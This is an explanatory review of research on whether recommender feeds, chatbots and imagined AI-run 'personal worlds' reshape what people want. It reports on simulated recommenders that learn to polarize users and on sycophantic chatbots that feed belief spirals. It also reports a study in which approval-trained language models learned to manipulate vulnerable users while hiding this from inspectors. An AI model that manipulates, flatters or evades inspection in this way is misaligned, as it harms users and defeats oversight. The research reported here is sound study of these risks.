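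Polarizing users brought the learner little more reward than a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Yet the learner settled on polarizing its users each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. They had deliberately chosen a learning method that provably converges on the best policy in a small problem like this one. Less thorough systems might stop at the harmless alternative, since it is nearly as good.

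The 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues compares a long-horizon recommender with a short-sighted one, for users who choose their preferences partly for convenience. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. They usually pick the items they like best, but with some randomness, which varies with their position on the circle. They are most predictable around 270 degrees and, to a lesser extent, around 80 degrees. Predictable users produce more engagement, so a recommender gains by moving people toward either of these attractors. The stronger one, around 270 degrees, is 140 degrees from the starting point, in a direction new users dislike.

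The table shows the average total scores when neither recommender faced any penalty for changing its users. Each row uses a different set of preferences to score the items that users picked.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Short-sighted recommender | Long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|
| The users' own at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The users' own at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 |
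| Those they would have had if shown random items | 2.01 | −1.09 |

Long-horizon training raised engagement by 31 percent. By the users' original preferences, though, what they consumed was worth slightly less than nothing.

Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change preferences, and that real settings may not have this property. The attractors are there by design, as is the polarization rule in the political simulation. Both experiments therefore show that ordinary training methods can find and use an incentive to influence users where one exists, but not how often one exists with real people.

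### A curator with a lifetime to plan

A curator could have a far longer horizon than any feed. Suppose that some change in Ann would permanently raise her daily rating by 0.1 points. Over 30 days, the change would add at most 3 points, so a curator with that horizon would lose by any campaign to change her that lowered her ratings by more than 3 points in total. Over 60 years, the change would add about 2,190 points, which is more than the 1,825 points lost if her ratings were 5 points below normal every day for a year.

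Designers often make a system give less weight to distant rewards. If each day counted 1 percent less than the day before, Ann's permanent gain would be worth only about 10 points. But a rating one year away would then count for less than 3 percent of today's, and the curator would have little reason to look after her health or education. A lifetime horizon would at least give weight to her old age and discourage brief thrills that she later regretted. It would not discourage changes that she never complains about, which are the hardest to detect from her ratings.

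The curator also has more ways to influence someone than a feed does. A feed acts through the items on a screen, and its users still have jobs and families that pull them in other directions. A curator could choose Ann's teachers, the neighbours whose opinion she cares about and the setbacks she meets, and it could spread a change over ten years that would be obvious if made in a week. Theorem 1 applies as long as the curator can reach one version of the person who is more profitable than the present one, and the more of the environment it controls, the more versions it can reach.

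An extremely capable curator might have less to gain from influence than a mediocre one. Some tastes are more profitable to a feed because it has more material for them, but a personal world could make whatever its occupant wanted. If a curator can already satisfy Ann perfectly, changing her can't raise its average, and the condition in Theorem 1 fails. This holds only for wishes that a simulation can fulfil completely, and only if the signal is already at its maximum. A simulation can't fulfil Ann's wish for a real wood outside the village. Her wish to become a serious cellist brings years of frustrating practice, and she would give better ratings if she were someone who loved applause. People also differ in how generously they rate, so a curator might gain by making even a well-served occupant a more generous rater.

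Yampolskiy assumes a well-aligned AI that won't hack its occupant, and accurate knowledge of people's values. He says the second assumption lets him set aside wireheading, in which a system triggers its reward signal directly instead of doing its job. Bob's case shows why accurate knowledge isn't enough, since the system there has perfect information about both of his reward functions. Ruling out hacking isn't enough either. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a recommender that changes its user leaves the reward function untouched, since a click is still worth one point and the user really does click. Because the user is part of the environment the system is meant to act on, they argue, most proposed remedies for systems that tamper with their own reward functions don't carry over.

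Whether a well-aligned curator would change its occupant for gain therefore depends on what "well-aligned" means. If it means satisfying the occupant's current wishes at each moment, even a perfectly obedient curator can have an incentive to change those wishes. If it means serving the occupant's Personal CEV, the answer depends on how the CEV is worked out and whether the curator can influence it. Carroll and colleagues examine seven other objectives and find that each can lead to undesirable influence or excessive caution. Yampolskiy's assumption could still hold, but only for a curator that already has a sound rule for which influences are acceptable.

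Such a rule would also need a way to tell what counts as influence. Carroll and colleagues define it by comparison with how the person's wishes would have developed if the system had done nothing. That works for a feed, because a company can switch it off. But a personal world consists of what its curator does, so if the curator did nothing, there would be no world. A world of random events would not be a neutral baseline either, because it would also change the occupant. Comparing with the occupant's life outside would be difficult too, because after twenty years inside, nobody could say with much confidence what that life would have been.

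The work on population-based training suggests another reason for Yampolskiy's advice against evolutionary competition between personal worlds. If operators copied the curators whose occupants reported the most satisfaction, they would favour curators that had made their occupants easier to satisfy, even if no curator had planned this.

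## Do recommender feeds already change what people want?

The simulated users in the last two sections drifted or polarized because researchers had programmed them to, and real users may respond differently. Since 2020, researchers have run several large experiments on social media feeds, most of them about politics. These experiments mainly measured opinions, or judgements on particular questions, such as whether a prosecution is fair. Someone can change an opinion after learning a new fact without changing their values, so a change of opinion is weaker evidence that feeds change what people want than a change of values would be.

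### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, added posts from other accounts and reordered everything. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to one of these feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the experiment tested the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off.

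Switching it on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25). It also shifted people's answers about policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all these questions (0.04 to 0.21). That is enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The shift was 0.11 for policy priorities (0.02 to 0.20), 0.08 for the belief that criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable (0.01 to 0.16), and 0.12 for pro-Kremlin views of the war in Ukraine (0.03 to 0.21). There was no measurable change in well-being, party identification or affective polarization (the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one).

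Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect on opinions. The index moved by 0.017 standard deviations, and the reported P-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. Reversing the effect of switching the algorithm on would have required a shift of −0.12, well outside that range.

| Answers in the final survey | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
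|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities matching Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

After seven weeks, newcomers to the algorithm answered much like people who had already been using it, so the effect may level off quickly instead of growing with every month of use. This comparison is only suggestive because the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment.

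Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises partly because the algorithm changes whom people follow. The algorithmic feed contained 27 percent more posts from political activists than the chronological feed, and 58 percent fewer from news organizations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative accounts (by 0.17 standard deviations, 0.03 to 0.31), especially those of activists. The chronological feed also shows posts from followed accounts, so people who turned the algorithm off would still see much of what it had introduced them to. Among participants who let a browser extension record their feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) for those who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had not.

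An earlier Facebook experiment by the economist Ro'ee Levy also suggests that following an account affects which websites people visit outside the feed. According to *Does diverse news decrease polarization*, people whom Levy encouraged to follow news outlets from the opposing political side visited those outlets' websites 79 percent more often over the next two weeks.

However, the evidence that the algorithm's effects persist comes from comparing different people, because nobody in the X experiment switched it on and then off again. Those who had originally chosen the chronological feed may have differed in other ways, such as having a stronger desire for control. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on age, education and similar traits, and the asymmetry remained, but they acknowledge that unmeasured differences could still contribute to it. The shift in opinion seems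 to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

### Why other experiments found so little

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones around the 2020 US election. The study included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users and lasted three months, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their polarization and political knowledge did not significantly change. In a companion experiment, the researchers removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. Those users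 learned less news, but their political attitudes stayed the same.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the algorithm on but made it show people less from sources that shared their politics. The experiment covered 23,377 users over three months. Such sources supplied 36.2 percent of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7 percent for the control group. The researchers detected no change in any of eight attitude measures and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The overall shift on X was about 0.12, so a slightly smaller effect on Facebook could have gone undetected. Meta took part in these studies but could not block their results.

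The asymmetry on X explains much of the Meta results. Each Meta experiment took something away from people who were already using the algorithm, as did the half of the X experiment that found no change in opinions. If the algorithm had already influenced whom those people followed, three months of a different feed might not undo its effects. The Meta experiments therefore can't show whether the algorithm ever had an effect, and nobody tested this by switching it on for people who had lived without it. The findings also conflict less than they first appear to, because the Meta studies focused on polarization, which X's algorithm did not change.

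The YouTube results need another explanation, because those researchers added political slant instead of removing it. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 8,883 people in total, on a site the researchers built to resemble YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. For some participants, two of the four recommendations matched the slant of the last video; for others, three did. The researchers manipulated more than 130,000 recommendations in this way.

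The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among conservatives, for example, they lowered the share of liberal videos chosen by 12 percentage points, about as much as if people had been choosing at random. But policy attitudes barely changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the three experiments could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04, and nearly all the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from one experiment, where attitudes shifted by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. In the fourth experiment, sequences of increasingly extreme videos had no more effect than sequences that stayed equally extreme throughout.

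Liu and colleagues argue that these results shift the burden of proof for claims that algorithms polarize people. This seems fair for claims about sudden changes in people's views. But their average session lasted 23 minutes, compared with seven weeks for the X experiment, and their site had no lasting feed in which newly followed channels could accumulate. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months or years of exposure.

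Two other experiments found that people who already use an algorithmic feed can still change when the ranking changes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to change how prominently hostile partisan posts appeared on X. The experiment had 1,256 participants, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Showing fewer of these posts for ten days reduced affective polarization by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

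Stray and colleagues then tested five alternative rankings on the desktop feeds of 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Most of the rankings favoured constructive posts or posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added reliable news. On average, they reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, including a reduction of about 1.5 degrees on the same scale. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or empathy for the other side. People's feelings can evidently still change after past exposure to an algorithm. But the final survey took place while the new rankings were still in use, so it can't show whether the improvement would last without them.

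### Tastes and habits

Tastes in entertainment might be easier to change than political opinions, but experiments on taste often measure only what people watch. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more recommendations from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and the researchers used the results to measure how recommendations redirect viewing. To find a change in taste, they would have had to check whether people still favoured the category after Netflix stopped promoting it. Even then, people might have kept watching it because the recommender kept suggesting it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a platform's temporary campaign to promote a social good raised engagement even after it ended,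 apparently because the recommender had learned from users' responses.

There is better evidence that feeds form habits. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, which they describe in *Digital addiction* (2026). For three weeks, they paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of social media and browsers on their phones. Use fell by 39 percent, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, a difference of about 8 percent. Using the apps less had made it easier to keep using them less, which implies that heavy use also makes later use more likely. In their original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2022), they add that people pay little attention to this effect when deciding how much to use their phones.

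Yet about 40 percent of participants wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth. When Allcott and colleagues gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits, 89 percent used it, and the group's social media use fell by 16 percent over 12 weeks. On average, people would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that people would use social media 31 percent less without self-control problems.

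These people resemble the person who believes in keeping fit but always takes the lift. Their habits had changed, but they could still judge those habits by standards the apps had not replaced. The experiment can't show whether the apps had weakened those standards over the years. The participants were also volunteers recruited through Facebook ads during the pandemic, before short videos became as common as they are now.

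### What people click and what they say they want

It is easier to tell from people's choices whether engagement is pulling them away from their own standards when their feeds differ from what they say they want. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about the first ten tweets in their algorithmic feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed, which made up a chronological feed (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). Users wanted the algorithm's selection slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18. The algorithm's selection also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations.

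For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' own values correlated on average at 0.302 with those in posts from accounts they followed (95% confidence interval 0.284 to 0.320), but at −0.150 with the values the algorithm amplified (−0.169 to −0.132). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

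Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible, because people often reply to posts they object to. X's ranking gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so it may treat an argument as a sign of interest and show users more posts like the one they argued with. They say this explanation still needs a causal test.

The study measured users' values at only one point in time, so it can't show whether they had changed. If the algorithm had been pulling users strongly towards the values it amplified, their own values would probably match those at least a little by now. The negative correlation is therefore weak evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one, since users' values could have started even further away.

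Asking people what they want would not remove the feed's influence either. Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets for each person by that person's stated wishes, which made the selection less angry and less partisan. But it became less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Milli and colleagues also point out that algorithms influence whom people follow over time. Algorithms could influence people's stated wishes too, so a curator that used questionnaires instead of clicks might still be measuring wishes it had helped to form.

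### How much of this is a change in values?

The experiments differ greatly in what they measured and for how long.

| Study | Period | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Seven weeks | Behaviour and political opinions |
| Guess and colleagues | Three months | Behaviour and political opinions |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Three months | Behaviour and political opinions |
| Liu and colleagues | About 23 minutes | Viewing behaviour and political opinions |
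| Piccardi and colleagues | Ten days | Feelings about political parties |
| Stray and colleagues | Up to six months | Behaviour, well-being and feelings about political parties |
| *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* | Five weeks | Viewing behaviour |
| Allcott and colleagues | Twelve weeks of limits, or three weeks of payments and a six-week follow-up | Behaviour, and wishes about one's own use |
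| Milli and colleagues | One survey session | Stated preferences about tweets |
| Epstein and colleagues | A snapshot, with engagement recorded for 24 hours | Stated values and behaviour |

These studies leave little doubt that feeds change behaviour. Feeds can also change some opinions, but the main evidence that a platform's own algorithm does so comes from an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, and the average shift was small. Party identification, which is probably closer to a value than an opinion about a news story is, did not move in that experiment. None of the studies measured the same people's values before and after a change of feed, so they don't settle the common claim that feeds designed to maximize engagement reshape their users' values. They also didn't track life goals, such as how much someone cares about having a family or being good at their job. Such goals may take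 years to change, and whether feeds affect them is still an open question.

It is also unclear whether engagement was the reason for the shift on X. The algorithm raised engagement and moved opinions, but Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether people became more engaged because their opinions had moved. X would have the influence incentive described in the previous section only if users' new opinions made them engage more. The shift could instead be a side effect of promoting posts that got many reactions.

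### What carries over to a personal world

The mechanism Gauthier and colleagues propose would probably carry over best to AI-run personal worlds. Suppose Ann's curator introduces her to twenty neighbours who love her concerts. If someone later replaced the curator with one that had no interest in her ratings, the neighbours would still be there, and Ann would still be fond of them. The new curator would learn her preferences from a life that the old one had arranged.

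The size of the effects is much harder to carry over to personal worlds. Political content made up only about 7 percent of what the median Facebook user saw in Nyhan and colleagues' data, and feed users also hear about politics from relatives, colleagues and other media. A personal world could supply nearly everything its occupant encounters. But we can't simply multiply the shift on X by the extra hours, because opinions there don't seem to keep moving at the same rate. If they did, the seven-week shift of 0.12 standard deviations would grow to about 0.9 in a year, yet people already on X's algorithm answered much like those who had just switched to it. Perhaps their lives outside X stopped the drift, in which case it might continue for much longer in a personal world. Or perhaps the algorithm had already changed the opinions of everyone it could, in which case the drift wouldn't necessarily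 last longer there.

Studies that found no effect are also hard to apply to personal worlds, because feed users can look elsewhere for what they miss. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment that reduced users' exposure to toxic posts. The users who had been most drawn to such posts shared less on the platform and tended to spend more time on other platforms, although the evidence for the extra time was borderline (P = 0.06). Their taste for toxic posts may have survived partly because they could satisfy it elsewhere. The occupant of a personal world might have nowhere else to go, so an intervention that fails to change people's tastes on a feed could succeed there.

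The same applies to tastes that a person would want to protect. Allcott and colleagues' participants could compare an hour on their phones with an hour spent with friends or asleep, and many decided they wanted to use their phones less. After twenty years in a personal world, an occupant could compare it only with old memories of life outside.

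## Do chatbots and AI companions change their users' values?

A chatbot is closer to a curator than a feed is, because it writes its reply for one person and can respond to what that person has just said, while a feed picks from things that other people have made. Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend gets an opinion on it, usually one that favours them. Researchers call this tendency to agree with and flatter the user "sycophancy".

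Most trials of chatbots have measured beliefs, moods or habits. A user can become more certain that they were right, feel more cheerful, or get used to chatting every evening without changing what they think matters.

### One conversation with a flatterer

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people in the United States to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

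Afterwards, on seven-point scales, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship (0.22 to 0.75) and 0.61 points more inclined to use the chatbot again for similar questions (0.33 to 0.88).

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. The effects were larger, at 2.07 and 1.55 points for feeling in the right and 1.34 and 1.04 points for willingness to repair. This may be because people are harder to sway about their own lives. A warmer tone did not detectably change these judgements. Telling people the reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but it influenced them just as much.

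Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot to compare with, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The gaps therefore combine the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. The questions also came right after one conversation, so the gaps may not last.

One statement in the repair measure is relevant to entrenchment. People rated whether they should change certain aspects of themselves so that the conflict would not happen again. Flattery lowered the combined score for this statement and two others, about apologizing and making things better. But being unwilling to change over one quarrel is very different from being unwilling to revise one's values.

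Rathje, Ye and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, report three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 people in total. Brief conversations with flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged their views had the opposite effect. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that either affirmed or questioned their views, and others discussed owning cats and dogs. Later experiments added abortion, immigration and healthcare, and newer models.

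In the third experiment, which tested facts and validation separately, one-sided facts drove the change in attitudes and validation drove people's enjoyment. A curator might therefore be able to keep its occupant happy with validation alone, without pushing their opinions further in the direction they already leaned. But if it did push them, the occupant would find it hard to notice. Participants thought the flattering chatbots were unbiased and the challenging ones were highly biased, and they consistently chose the flattering ones.

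### Liking it less and wanting it more

Trials lasting weeks can show whether such effects fade. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied its friendliness with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it. The friendliest version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the relationship, while the least friendly was cold and formal.

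The table compares people who had the friendlier versions with people who had the colder ones. Points are out of 100, and SD stands for standard deviations.

| Outcome | Kind of change | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling better after a conversation | Mood | 2.5 points (1.4 to 3.7) |
| Seeing the chatbot as more of a friend than a tool | Belief | 14.5 points (11.7 to 17.3) |
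| Wanting AI companionship in future | Preference | 5.8 points (3.2 to 8.5) |
| Emotional health after a month | Well-being | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after a month | Well-being | 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

At first, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging. By the twentieth conversation the gap was only 4 points, because the friendly versions had lost some of their appeal and the cold ones had gained some. So users of the friendlier versions grew bored, which might slow preference drift, but this didn't reduce their attachment. They reported more sadness when conversations ended than users of the cold versions did, and this difference grew over the month even as people felt less understood.

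Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. The two usually go together but can diverge, most severely in addiction. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by how their liking and wanting had changed, and 23 percent had come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They put everyone in one of the four groups, including people whose feelings had barely changed, so this figure isn't a rate of addiction. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more ended up in this group. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be ordinary sadness about saying goodbye.

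The increased wish for AI companionship is a change in preference. The evidence for it is better than most of the research on feeds offers, because Kirk and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random and asked about the wish before and after the month. The month of friendly conversation also made people slightly more likely to believe that AI is conscious, by 4.9 points. But the final survey came as the conversations ended, so it can't show whether either change lasted. In a separate study of 1,506 people, a single conversation had no detectable effect on the wish for AI companionship a month later.

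*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, run jointly by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text or voice. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. For the same amount of use, voice users were less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. Those who used the more expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower on dependence, on a five-point scale.

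People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end of the trial, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month may have led to heavy use rather than the other way around. The two trials' results on intimate subjects also seem to conflict, but both could be right because the comparison groups differ. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people assigned personal topics became slightly less dependent on the chatbot than people who could talk about anything. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed emotional topics relied on the chatbot more than people who discussed politics.

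There are also some signs of benefit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) cites an earlier finding that structured chatbot conversations improved well-being in the short term, though this finding came from a single measurement in a laboratory.

### Does it change how people see each other?

A companion could also change what its users expect from other people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 people. By the end of a three-week study, users were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to a flattering chatbot as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social lives. When people could choose between chatbot styles, most preferred the flattering one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

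*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personalization contributes to such effects. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for relationship advice. One group's chatbot had their answers to a long questionnaire, another's had access to their earlier conversations, and a third's had neither. Closeness to the chatbot grew at about the same rate in all three groups. Participants became less comfortable asking other people for advice, except in the questionnaire group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a file of facts seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend.

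They also asked participants what is acceptable for people in general, which comes closer to measuring values than the other questions do. After five days, participants were more accepting of people seeking friendship or care from chatbots and telling them intimate things. This may only be the effect of getting used to a new technology, and the study had no group without a chatbot for comparison. Personalization did not strengthen the change, and both personalized groups ended up slightly less accepting of seeking advice from chatbots than the group whose chatbot knew nothing about them.

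In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations also made little difference to most outcomes. A personal world is defined by its fit to one person, but in these trials tailoring had less effect than warmth and repetition did. That is some evidence against the idea that tailoring is what changes people. However, the chatbots used what they knew only to make their replies more relevant. A curator that had learned which events led Ann to give high ratings could use that knowledge quite differently.

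### Handing over value judgements

Outside trials, people sometimes ask a chatbot to decide what is right. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. A language model rated the conversations so that no person had to read them.

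The team rated how far users let the AI make moral judgements for them. In a moderate case, someone might regularly ask whether they are a good person. In a severe case, they might say that they trust only the AI's ethical guidance. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The team also rated the potential for false beliefs and for handing personal decisions to the AI. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems.

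The researchers then looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of all conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent they had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that the AI drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The team found no case in which a user's value judgements had become distorted.

This null result is weak evidence, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. A single transcript rarely shows what someone valued beforehand, so the researchers relied on markers such as expressions of regret. Someone whose values had changed completely would have nothing to regret, so a search like this would miss people like Ann, who now loves applause and is content.

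Asking for a moral judgement isn't the same as changing your values, either. People have long taken such questions to priests and grandmothers, and Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself. But it does give the adviser a chance to influence the person's values, and a curator would have that chance every day.

### What training on approval teaches

Developers often train chatbots on a kind of satisfaction signal, people's ratings of their replies. As with recommenders, this can create an incentive to influence users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate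 those users while behaving properly with everyone else. An inspector who sampled a few typical conversations could easily have missed the manipulation.

Later work with real people suggests that approval can reward the wrong things outside simulations too. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. They also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will favour and that developers use to score a chatbot during training. Although this model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score. They add that users may simply want to defer.

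Kirk and colleagues' results point to another problem with ratings. Developers usually collect them after single conversations, when a friendly chatbot has its greatest advantage. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Either training on approval or deliberate design could explain the rise. None of these studies trained a chatbot on real users' approval and then checked whether the users changed, so the complete loop has been shown only in simulation.

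### Would a perfectly rational user drift too?

Some users have come to believe extraordinary things after long conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes an accountant with no history of mental illness who became convinced within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. The paper uses a mathematical model to test whether flattery could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly.

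In their example, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe. In the model, vaccines are safe, but she starts out only 50 percent confident that they are. In each round she says either that they are safe or that they aren't, with a probability equal to her current confidence in that opinion. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one of them. She updates her confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

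If she takes the chatbot to be impartial, each report multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in favour of the side it supports. To become 99 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she needs odds of 99 to 1, which takes 12 more reports that support danger than reports that support safety, because 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130. A chatbot that really is impartial gives a misleading report only 40 percent of the time, so the chance that it ever gives her 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones is (2/3)¹², or less than 1 percent.

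Now suppose the chatbot always tells the truth but picks whichever fact supports her opinion. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, it can support her unless both pieces of evidence point to safety, so it reports a misleading fact 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²). As she becomes more convinced, she voices the false opinion more often and gets more support for it. If the chatbot can also make things up and flatters her in every reply, she has a 50 percent chance of ending up convinced that vaccines are dangerous.

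Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds for each level of flattery. Even when only a tenth of the replies were flattering, more simulated users became convinced of the falsehood than with an impartial chatbot.

However, these users reason well from the false assumption that their adviser is impartial. Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may flatter her, and how it would do so, but not how often. She went wrong much less often, but when 10 to 50 percent of the replies were flattering, she still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 percent, she quickly noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the chatbot. By probability theory, if she starts undecided and her assumptions about the chatbot are right, she will become 99 percent sure of a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the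 levels of flattery she thought possible. Her remaining risk is therefore small, but across a billion users it would still affect many people.

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) builds a broader argument on this model. Yao calls the drift that remains with an ideal user "structural drift" and treats it as the minimum for any long conversation. But Yao is mainly concerned with a different process, in which a chatbot responds less and less to what the user has just said and more to the picture of them it has built up. In Yao's invented example, an exhausted office worker keeps refusing to write a report, and an assistant that knows they fear losing their job talks them into it. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot builds no such picture and simply flatters each opinion as it comes. Their model therefore can't establish a minimum for this second kind of drift, and Yao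 offers no data that would.

The model doesn't set a minimum for real people's false beliefs either. Its user reasons perfectly, but she has no other source of information and never leaves the conversation. A real person who reasons less well can ask a doctor. But in a personal world the doctor might be simulated too, so the model may describe an occupant better than today's chatbot users.

The model also does not represent values directly, because its user has only a belief about one fact, but beliefs can affect values. If Ann's curator told her only the encouraging facts about her concerts and the discouraging ones about her practice, all of them true, she might reasonably conclude that she would never be a serious cellist. She could then give up an ambition that better-chosen facts would have sustained.

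### A few hours of conversation

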